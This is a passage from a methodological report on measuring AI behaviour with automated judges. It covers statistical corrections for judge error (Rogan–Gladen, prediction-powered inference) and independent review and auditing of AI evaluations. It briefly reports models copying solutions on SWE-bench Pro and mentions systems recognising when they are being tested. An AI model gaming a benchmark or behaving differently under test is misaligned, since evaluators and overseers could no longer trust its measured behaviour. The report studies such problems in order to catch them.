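The reviewers decided that 16 of the supposed misses were not harmful and that two of the supposed false alarms were harmful. The team did not re-examine the 516 responses on which the scorer and the original label agreed.

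Because the reviewers check only disputed responses, the measured error can only fall or stay the same, even if they are no more accurate than the original labellers. Changing the label on a disputed response always turns a disagreement into an agreement, and the reviewers have no chance to change the label on an undisputed response, which would create a disagreement.

Some of the 516 undisputed labels are probably wrong. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample, and their kappa of 0.80 implies that they disagreed on roughly 10% of those responses. If the scorer and the label were both wrong on 3% of the undisputed responses, or about 15, the scorer's error count after relabelling would rise from 66 (11%) to 81 (13.5%), close to the original 14%.

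Medical testers call this practice discrepant resolution. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration's advice to makers of medical tests, pays special attention to its problems. The agency considered the practice inadequate on its own for evaluating a new test against an imperfect standard, according to *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*, a trade-press report in The Gray Sheet on an earlier draft of the guidance.

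Investigating disagreements is still useful if the original rates remain the main result. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infections in joint fluid, did further tests on discordant samples but did not use the results to recalculate the panel's performance. Timm and colleagues use the adjusted rates in their main text but also publish the original ones, so readers can see how much the relabelling changed the rates.

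The difference was greatest for GPT-5.5. The original labellers had found five harmful responses from this model, and the scorer had missed all five. The reviewers reclassified all five as safe, so the miss rate went from 100% to undefined. None of the labelled responses from Claude Opus 4.7 were harmful either. The scorer's sensitivity was therefore measured only on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and it may differ for models with stronger safeguards.

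For Gemini and Grok, the team also balanced the sample between responses the scorer had flagged and responses it had not, so the 23.6% is not a reliable estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. Of the 206 responses the scorer had not flagged, 58 (28%) were harmful. Suppose the scorer flags 200 of every 1,000 responses from these models, and 194 of those are harmful. If 28% of the other 800 are also harmful, the scorer misses about 225, or 54% of all the harmful responses. The leaderboard could then be understating how often these two models' safeguards fail. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their testing may have missed some successful attacks.

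An evaluator can make relabelling fairer by including undisputed replies. In the 400-reply table, the judge and the reference labels disagree on 48 replies and agree on 352. The evaluator could mix the 48 with a random quarter of the 352, which is 88 replies, and have someone relabel them all without knowing which were disputed. Suppose the reviewer overturns the reference labels on 12 of the 48 disputed replies and two of the 88 undisputed ones. Two errors in a quarter of the undisputed replies suggest about eight in all 352, so the judge made an estimated 48 − 12 + 8 = 44 errors, or 11%. Relabelling only the disagreements would have given 36, or 9%.

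Even this procedure misses errors that come from the codebook, because the judge, the original labellers and the reviewer may all repeat them. To find these, the evaluator needs readers who work from the definition of unwarranted agreement and are free to question the codebook.

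## Correct the reported rate for the scorer's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs in each direction can estimate the true rate from the reported one. The evaluator can measure these errors with a calibration set, which is a set of replies that both people and the judge have labelled. Here, the calibration set is the 400 labelled replies in the earlier table, on which the judge had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

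Suppose a new system answers 5,000 messages, each containing a false claim. The judge marks 800 of the replies as endorsements, so the reported rate of unwarranted agreement is 16%.

### Solving for the true rate

The starting point is the formula already used to calculate what a scorer would report, with 1 − specificity as the false-alarm rate:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

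Solving this equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists know this formula as the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models used as judges. For the new system,

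true rate = (0.16 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.70 = 8.6%

The counts confirm this. If 8.6% of the 5,000 replies are endorsements, there are about 429. The judge correctly marks 343 of them and wrongly marks 457 of the other 4,571, for a total of 800 replies marked as endorsements.

Only 343 of the 800 marked replies are real endorsements, so the judge's precision is 43%. It was 67% on the calibration set, where endorsements were more common. The correction fixes the total but not the individual verdicts, so anyone looking through the marked replies for examples of unwarranted agreement will still find mostly false alarms.

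With these error rates, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below 33% and too low when it is above 33%. A system that endorsed 60% of false claims would have a reported rate of 52%.

The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. Here it is 0.70, so the reported rate rises by 7 points for every 10-point rise in the true rate. The random program from the discussion of crosswalks marks 30% of endorsements and 30% of everything else, so its J is 0 and the formula has no solution. It should have none, because the program's verdicts contain no information about the replies.

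The correction treats the reference labels as correct, so any dispute about what counts as an endorsement also affects the corrected rate. The correction also works with more than two labels, but this takes more calibration data. For example, an evaluator who scores partial concessions separately needs to know how often the judge gives each label to replies of each true type.

### How wide the interval is

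The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and each has sampling error. Lee and colleagues combine them in one formula:

variance = [R(1 − R) ÷ n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀ + T² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

R is the reported rate, T the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The judge scored n replies, and the calibration set contains m₁ endorsements and m₀ other replies (80 and 320 in the example).

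| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 5,000 = 0.000027 | 10% |
| Specificity | 0.914² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 320 = 0.000235 | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 0.086² × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 80 = 0.000015 | 5% |

The three terms add up to 0.000277. Dividing by 0.70² gives a variance of 0.000565, and its square root is a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore about 3.9% to 13.2%. Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted version that works better in small samples, which gives 3.5% to 13.1% here.

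An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 16% with an interval from 15% to 17%, which excludes the corrected rate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

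Having the judge score an unlimited number of replies would reduce the margin only from 4.7 points to 4.4. Labelling more replies that endorse nothing would reduce it much more, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. If the evaluator had instead labelled 200 endorsements and 200 other replies, the margin would be 5.7 points.

The evaluator could more simply ignore the judge and have people label a random 400 of the new system's own replies, which would give a margin of only 2.7 points. Lee and colleagues work out when correction is more precise than this, assuming the judge can score unlimited replies. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, correction is more precise only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If both are 95%, the range is 6% to 94%. If both are below about 85%, labelling the replies directly is more precise whatever the true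 rate.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI responses. None was accurate enough for correction to be more precise, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The usual argument for the correction is therefore that an evaluator can reuse the same labels for new systems without taking more human time.

### One calibration set for two systems

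Suppose a second system answers the same 5,000 messages and has a reported rate of 20%. If the judge's error rates are the same for its replies, the corrected rate is

(0.20 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.70 = 14.3%

The correction has widened the gap between the systems from 4 points to 5.7. But if the second system is more courteous and the judge's specificity on its replies is only 86%, the corrected rate is

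(0.20 + 0.86 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.86 − 1) = 9.1%

The gap shrinks to 0.5 points. A difference of 4 points in specificity accounts for nearly all of the apparent difference between the systems.

This problem does not show up in the usual confidence interval. When both systems share one calibration set, specificity cancels out of the comparison, leaving the difference in reported rates divided by J. The 95% interval for this estimate runs from about 3.4 to 8.0 points, even if the evaluator treats the two sets of replies as independent. If the second system's specificity is really 86%, the true gap is 0.5 points, well below that interval.

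Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies this problem and derives a formula for the error. When an evaluator corrects one system's rate with error rates measured on another,

error = [T × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − T) × (difference in specificity)] ÷ J

T is the true rate of the system being corrected, each difference is that system's own value minus the borrowed one, and J is calculated from the borrowed values. For the second system, the error is (0.909 × 0.04) ÷ 0.70, or 5.2 points, the difference between 14.3% and 9.1%. Because the formula divides by J, the same mismatch produces a larger error when the judge is weak.

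Fiedler also tested shared calibration on real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key gave each model's true accuracy. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. For shared calibration, Fiedler used labels for Qwen's responses only.

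| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In both subjects, correcting with shared calibration gave a result further from the truth than the raw verdicts did. In biology, it put Gemma 33 points behind when Gemma was ahead. The judge marked 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses as correct but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and its J for Gemma was 0.09. Separate calibration avoided the confident mistake, but its interval was too wide to be useful.

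Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between them, both with confidence intervals. A clear difference means the systems should not share a calibration set. The difference was clear in biology. In mathematics, its interval included zero but shared calibration still failed, so Fiedler treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration set.

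In the invented example, with 320 non-endorsing replies labelled for each system, the 4-point difference between 90% and 86% specificity has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the evaluator would often fail to detect it. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,000 such replies from each system.

Raw verdicts can also give the right difference between two models by luck. On law questions, the same judge put Gemma at 72.3% and Qwen at 69.8%, when their true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both scores were about 39 points too high, so the errors nearly cancelled out, but nobody could have known this without the answer key.

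### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It corrects the judge's average error without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

1. People label a random sample of the system's replies.
2. The judge scores that sample and all the remaining replies.
3. The evaluator subtracts the people's rate from the judge's rate on the labelled sample.
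4. The evaluator subtracts this difference from the judge's rate on the remaining replies.

Suppose people label 400 of the first system's 5,000 replies and find 36 endorsements, or 9%. The judge marks 68 of the same 400, or 17%, including 29 of the real endorsements. It marks 16% of the other 4,600 replies. The judge's rate is 8 percentage points too high on the labelled sample, so the corrected estimate is 16% − 8% = 8%.

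A refined version, PPI++, starts from the people's rate and adjusts it only partly towards the judge's results:

estimate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on the remaining replies − judge's rate on the labelled replies)

The evaluator chooses the weight λ that minimizes the variance of the estimate. λ is near 0 when the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the labels, and it rises towards 1 as the judge improves. Here λ is about 0.37, so the estimate is 9% + 0.37 × (16% − 17%) = 8.6%.

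The same 400 labels give these results under each method.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 9.0% | ±2.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 7.6% | ±4.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.0% | ±3.4 points |
| PPI++ | 8.6% | ±2.4 points |

Only PPI++ improves on using the human labels alone. Matching it without the judge would take about 540 human-labeled replies, so the judge's 4,600 further verdicts add as much as about 140 human labels, and a better judge would add more.

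The order of the last three rows holds beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any judge that is imperfect but better than chance, and that PPI++ has even lower variance. The proof assumes that the labelled replies are a random sample of the replies under study.

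Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using about 10% of the votes for each of three pairs of models as labels, or only 40 to 50 labels per pair. The 90% intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they barely narrowed the possible range of 0% to 100%. The intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should.

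### When the labels come from other systems

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction despite its wider intervals, because it can remain accurate when the calibration set and the replies under study have different true rates. For example, the 400 replies in the original table came from several systems, and 20% were endorsements, compared with 8.6% for the new system.

On the calibration set, the judge's rate was 24%, 4 points above the 20% that people found. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 4 points from the new system's 16% and give 12%. PPI++ would give about 15.5%, because it starts from the 20% that people found in the older replies. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 8.6%, which is correct as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same.

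The two papers are mathematically consistent but make different assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume a random sample and leave differences between calibration and test data to future work. Lee and colleagues allow the true rate to differ between the two sets but assume that the judge's error rates stay the same, arguing that evaluators commonly use the same judge and instructions for both.

Fiedler's results are evidence against relying on that assumption, because the same judge with the same instructions had very different error rates for two models. He also shows that prediction-powered inference does not avoid the problem, because adapting it to correct one system's rate with another system's labels makes it algebraically identical to the Rogan–Gladen correction.

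As a partial remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for different kinds of reply and correcting each group before combining them. For unwarranted agreement, the evaluator could separate replies that open with a courtesy from those that do not. This would address the judge's best-known fault, but each group would need its own labels.

An evaluator who can label a random sample from every system should therefore use PPI++. If only older labels from other systems are available, the Rogan–Gladen correction is the better choice, but the evaluator should also show how much the result changes under plausible differences in specificity. For the second system, the evaluator would report both 14.3% and 9.1%.

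PPI++ does not fully correct for a poor judge either. In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, with labels for both models, it estimated the difference at −0.7 points, close to the true +0.3. In biology, it correctly showed Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.2 points (interval 9.0 to 19.5), when the true lead was 4.8.

### Corrected rates below zero

The Rogan–Gladen correction can produce impossible results. With a specificity of 90%, a judge should mark about 10% of replies even if a system never endorses a false claim. If a third system had a reported rate of 7%, its corrected rate would be (0.07 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = −4.3%. Either the judge is more specific on this system's replies, or the estimate of 90% is too low. Evaluators often replace a negative rate with zero, but they should also publish the original figure because it may indicate a calibration error.

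*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) reports this problem in an audit of language models that recommend films, toys and local businesses. The models sometimes recommend titles that are not in the catalogue, and a judge decided whether each title matched an entry. To check the judge, Ravikumar labelled 201 recommendations by hand. Only three of the labelled film titles were missing from the film catalogue, MovieLens. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, three of the four models had negative estimated rates of missing titles.

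Ravikumar attributes this to having only three labels of that kind, but his published figures suggest another cause. They imply that 43 of the labelled titles were films, and that the judge correctly identified all three missing ones but wrongly marked one of the other 40 as missing. That is a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, which is higher than the reported rate for three of the four models.

| Model | Reported rate of missing titles | Corrected rate |
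|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | −1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | −1.3% |
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | −0.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.7% | +0.2% |

The corrected rates in the table are a reconstruction, but they reproduce the three negative results. More labels for missing titles would not have prevented those results. They would help estimate sensitivity, which is also very uncertain because three correct verdicts out of three are compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 29%.

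The one mistake in 40 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.1% to 13%. To correct reported rates near 1%, an evaluator has to know the false-alarm rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. If the true rate were 0.5%, estimating it to within 0.3 percentage points would take more than 2,000 labelled titles that are in the catalogue.

Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main results, which was sensible for films. Correction worked better for the toy catalogue, where 41 of the 78 labelled titles were missing. It widened the range of the four models' rates from 49.3–61.0% to 44.4–65.4%, and toys still had far more missing titles than the other two catalogues.

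### A consistency check on the MLCommons figures

An evaluator can also use the correction to test whether published error rates could apply to published results. The error rates that Maple and colleagues measured for the MLCommons scorer were too high to fit the benchmark's unsafe rates, and the correction turns that conflict into an impossible result. With the published sensitivity (83.6%), specificity (62.1%) and unsafe rate for altered requests (18.65%), the true rate would be

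(0.1865 + 0.621 − 1) ÷ (0.836 + 0.621 − 1) = −42%

The result for plain requests is −59%. This is arithmetic on the published figures, not a finding of the benchmark's makers.

Maple and colleagues define the published false-positive figure of 37.9% as the share of non-violating responses that the scorer judged to be violating. The conflict would disappear if the figure were instead the share of flagged responses that were actually safe. Sampling error is not a plausible explanation either, because even if only 100 of the 859 human-labelled responses were safe, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate would go no lower than about 29%.

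The labelled responses came from different starting requests and a different set of systems, so they may have contained a different mix of safe responses, which could explain the conflict. The difficulty of judging responses to altered requests does not explain it, because the 18.65% also comes from altered requests.

This is plausible because the scorer first looks for refusals and counts a clear refusal as safe without further scoring. False alarms should therefore occur mostly among safe responses that engage with the request. Suppose, for illustration, that the 37.9% applies only to those responses and that the scorer never flags a refusal. The following mix would then match the published rate.

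| Kind of response | Share of responses | Share flagged | Contribution to the reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 10% | 83.6% | 8.4 points |
| Safe, but engages with the request | 27% | 37.9% | 10.2 points |
| Refusal | 63% | 0% | 0 points |
| All responses | 100% | | 18.6 points |

The false-positive rate across all safe responses would be only about 11%, even though the scorer's error rate on each kind of response is unchanged. Specificity is an average over the safe responses in a set, so it can change with the mix of responses even when the judge and its instructions stay the same. Likewise, a judge's specificity for unwarranted agreement depends on how many of the corrections are courteous.

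Other mixes of responses fit the 18.65% equally well. The true unsafe rate could be 5% if 38% of responses were safe but engaged with the request, or 15% if only 16% were. Under the same assumptions, any true rate up to about 22% is possible. Narrowing that range would require human labels for a random sample of the benchmark's own responses. The sample would preferably cover every system, because Maple and colleagues found that the labels seemed to vary more between systems than between annotators.

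## Obtain external review of the measurement

Every correction so far rests on the evaluator's own choices, such as the wording of the codebook, so a mistake in those choices can remain after all the corrections have been made. People who neither built the measurement nor depend on its result are more likely to notice such a mistake.

Developers often do without external reviewers. Stanford HAI's workshop account, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, quotes Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence as saying that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". When an evaluation has been externally reviewed, readers need to know what the reviewer did, because the term can mean an afternoon's reading or months of testing.

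### What a reviewer can do

The table lists five kinds of review for a test of unwarranted agreement, from the shallowest to the deepest.

| What the reviewer does | Errors this can reveal | Errors this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the documentation | No ruling on partial concessions; messages only about trivia; figures that contradict each other | Anything the developer left out or reported wrongly |
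| Reruns the code | Arithmetic mistakes; dropped replies; settings that differ from the published ones | Mistakes that the judge repeats on every run |
| Relabels a sample of replies | The judge's false alarms and misses; careless human labels | Faults in the codebook, if the reviewer has to follow it |
| Writes new messages | Missing topics; signs that the system trained on the old messages | Good behaviour that appears only in tests |
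| Tests on messages the developer never sees | Tuning of the system to known messages | Faults in the hidden messages, unless someone else checks them |

Reviewers can learn a lot from reading alone if the developer publishes enough. MLCommons' error rates conflicted with its benchmark results, and readers could see this only because MLCommons published the error rates as well as the unsafe rates.

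Rerunning the code is better at exposing selective reporting than at finding the judge's mistakes, but only if the reviewer can see every run. If a team tried five sets of messages and reported only the lowest score, rerunning the reported set would just reproduce that score. Looking at what the systems did during a run also helps, and is how Artificial Analysis caught models copying solutions in SWE-bench Pro.

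Reviewers who relabel replies should do it twice, first using only the definition of unwarranted agreement and then using the developer's codebook. If they find 40 endorsements the first time and 120 the second, the codebook is at fault.

Results on new messages need a comparison too. Suppose a system endorses 4% of the false claims in the developer's 400 messages and 9% of those in a reviewer's 200 new ones. The 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The system may have trained on the old messages, or the new ones may be harder. To distinguish these explanations, the reviewer can give both sets to several systems that cannot have trained on either. If those systems also do worse on the new messages, difficulty explains at least part of the gap.

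### How many replies to read

Reviewers may read a few dozen replies, find nothing wrong and report that the judge works. Consider the system that answered 5,000 messages. The judge marked 800 of the replies as endorsements and left 4,200 unmarked. With a sensitivity of 80%, it missed about 86 of the system's 429 endorsements, so about 2% of the unmarked replies are misses. If a reviewer reads 60 unmarked replies at random, the chance of finding no misses is

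(1 − 86 ÷ 4,200)⁶⁰ = 29%

More than a quarter of such reviews would therefore find no misses by a judge that overlooks one endorsement in five.

A clean result can establish only an upper limit on the share of misses. If a check of n replies finds none, the upper 95% limit is about 3 ÷ n when n is large, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true share of misses is p, the chance of finding none in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The same rule gave the earlier limit of 3% for faulty claims after a clean check of 100 messages.

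The table applies the rule to the 4,200 unmarked replies. The last column assumes that the judge caught 343 endorsements, as in the earlier calculation.

| Unmarked replies read, with no misses found | Upper limit on the share of misses | Upper limit on the number of misses | Lowest sensitivity compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 210 | 62% |
| 150 | 2% | 84 | 80% |
| 300 | 1% | 42 | 89% |
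| 1,000 | 0.3% | 13 | 96% |

The reviewer would have to read about 145 unmarked replies to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. False alarms are much easier to find, because 457 of the 800 marked replies (57%) endorse nothing. The first ten marked replies would probably include five or six false alarms.

These calculations assume that the reviewer chooses the replies at random and labels them correctly. If the developer chooses the replies, the limits do not apply. A reviewer who wrongly labels 2% of ordinary replies as endorsements would report about as many false misses as real ones. At least two people should therefore label each reply independently.

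### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer's independence depends on who pays, who selects the reviewer and who controls publication. The reviewer also needs sufficient access, because they cannot check what the developer withholds.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose detailed rules for auditors of the most advanced AI developers. They hold that payment should not depend on the findings. Because an auditor who hopes for more work still has a reason to please the client, they also want auditors to avoid relying heavily on any one client. They acknowledge that the limit typical in other fields, 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees from one client, may be hard to meet in an industry with so few clients.

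Developers could instead pay into a common pool. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start with money from its founding members. A reviewer would then depend less on the company under review. The money would still come from the industry, so it would matter a great deal who appointed the reviewers.

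A developer that chooses which reviews to publish can make a poor measurement look sound, even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose the judge has a serious fault and each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding it. A developer that commissions one review has a 40% chance of a favourable result. If it commissions three separate reviews and publishes only a favourable one, the chance rises to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. The simplest protection for readers is a public record of every review a developer commissions, made before anyone knows the results.

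The developer still needs a chance to correct the reviewer's mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in a draft report and respond on the record to its conclusions. A company could publish a summary instead of the full report, but the auditor would have to attest that the summary is fair.

External evaluators often have little access and little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access to a model in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model messages and read its outputs. With grey-box access, they can also see some internal data, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words. With white-box access, they can examine and modify all of its internal data. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces false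 negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous capability. More time and information can also reduce false positives, because evaluators can repeat tests and understand the context better. Yet Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Someone reviewing a judge that detects unwarranted agreement needs the saved replies, the judge's verdicts and instructions, the human labels, the codebook and a log of every run. Without the saved replies, a reviewer could not check the verdicts behind the published score, even with access to the system's internals. That access is more useful for checking whether the system recognises when it is being tested.

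Peer review at a conference or journal is largely independent, since the authors do not normally pay or choose the reviewers. But it is usually shallow, because most reviewers only read the paper. They can object to a vague definition or a missing confidence interval but will rarely relabel replies. Even obvious gaps get through. For example, most of the conference papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed lacked uncertainty estimates.

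### Emerging standards for outside evaluators

Evaluators have started to write down the conditions they need. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, announced a network of independent evaluation organisations and a new standard for their work, AEF-1, on its *AI Evaluator Forum* event page. AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations (quoted in Charnock and colleagues), including enough technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation.

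AEF-1 also covers independence. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. They also cite AEF-1 in arguing that payment should not depend on results and that evaluators should be free to define metrics and criteria for success. The freedom to define metrics and criteria matters most for unwarranted agreement, because a reviewer who had to accept the developer's codebook could not report that it counts courtesy as agreement. The access requirement is more open to dispute, since a developer might consider the 400 replies sufficient while the reviewer also wants the unreported runs.

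Brundage, of the research organisation AVERI, and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, some internal information | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
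| AAL-2 | Months; some access to internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Careless safety practices; cherry-picked evaluation results | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
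| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

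The levels describe confidence in an audit's conclusions about a company, so a high level does not by itself validate a score. One suggested conclusion for AAL-2 is that the auditors "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations". Auditors could truthfully write the equivalent about the faulty judge. Brundage and colleagues separately ask auditors to ensure that evaluations measure what they claim to measure and reflect real conditions of use. Readers should look for evidence of these checks in the audit report, whatever its level.

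### Reviewing a metric and auditing a developer

Reviewing a metric means checking whether its scores support a stated interpretation, whereas auditing a developer means checking whether the company followed the law, its own policies or some other set of rules. As with certificates for management systems, a company can pass such an audit even if its judge is faulty, or have an excellent judge and ignore the judge's results.

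NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, distinguishes evaluations that check whether a system performs as its developer claims from those that apply criteria independent of the claims. NTIA notes that checking claims more readily gives a yes-or-no finding, and that consumer protection law often provides remedies if a claim is false. However, the claim "our judge scored this system at 30%" would pass a review that only checks whether the judge gave that score, so the reviewer must also ask what the score means.

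Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315, in July 2026. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes it as the first state law to require third-party audits. The act requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit report must evaluate whether the developer substantially complied with the Act and assess the developer's internal controls. Auditors must have proven expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends them to the state within 30 days.

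This is an audit of a developer. It would cover a scorer's error rates if the developer's framework committed it to measuring them, because the auditor would then have to check whether it had. Without such a commitment, a developer might comply with its framework while using a poor scorer. The framework also concerns catastrophic risks, so most scores for unwarranted agreement would fall outside it.

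California's AB 1405 focuses on the auditors. One draft on LegiPlex, a website that tracks legislation, would require a state agency to create a system by 1 January 2027 for AI auditors to enrol and for people to report misconduct. Another draft there would bar an enrolled auditor from conducting an audit if it has a financial interest. The audit report would have to give the results and explain how the client can meet state law and generally accepted industry standards. These rules would make auditors more accountable, but an auditor could follow them without relabelling any replies.

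Recent voluntary commitments leave similar gaps. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, so it too concerns how companies are run. In the same month, Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators and OpenAI pledged to match this, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators working inside a company could examine its scorers far more closely than an annual auditor could, but this will depend on whether they can see every run, choose which replies to relabel and publish their findings.

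A completed audit under any of these arrangements does not prove that a system is safe. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. It still values them as a check on companies' claims and an incentive to improve.

### NIST's tests on hidden data

In July 2026, NIST launched a scheme that tests models on outside experts' datasets and offers the deepest kind of review in the first table. Under NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data providers also supply the task, and developers submit their models voluntarily. NIST acts as a neutral third party and publishes each eligible model's scores with the metric and measures of uncertainty.

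The programme began with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *AITE FAQ* lists the tests, which cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, adding very few tests in the first, and hopes to offer hundreds eventually.

Hiding the test data also hides mistakes in the items, so it does not validate the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible. When the items are hidden, someone other than the model's developer has to do this in confidence.

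NIST also warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, because the programme has so few of each. NIST does not endorse the products it tests. A developer that scored well could fairly report its score on a particular hidden dataset, but a broader claim would need the same evidence as before.

### When a developer's own models do the rating

Outside review would be useful even for a carefully made measure such as Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its Claude models "lead". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and disclosed that its own models had made the ratings.

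The February figure implies that the rater's false-alarm rate on February's work was below 1%, provided the rater is at least as likely to report leadership where it exists as where it does not. A constant false-alarm rate therefore cannot explain the rise to 26%. But the error rates may have changed. Anthropic might have used a different model as the rater, or Claude might have helped with many more tasks, giving the rater more chances to mistake help for leadership.

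Outsiders could test this by rating a random sample of the work from each month without seeing the models' ratings. With 300 pieces of work from August, their estimate would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points if the true share were 26%. They would also need to examine the definition, because people can reasonably disagree about what it means for a model to lead work under human supervision.

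### Cost, confidentiality and leaked items

Many developers will object first to the cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most limited audit could cost $300,000, but checking one judge is a much smaller job. If two people each label 150 unmarked and 50 marked replies, at two minutes per reply, the labelling takes about 13 hours in total. Preparing the data and writing the report will take longer, but a small evaluator could still afford the review.

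Outside reviews also take the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate the work and use common standards to shorten negotiations. A developer with many scores can start by having those that affect a decision reviewed. The French evaluation institute INESIA gives similar advice for evaluators with limited resources, in a paper that UK AISI summarises.

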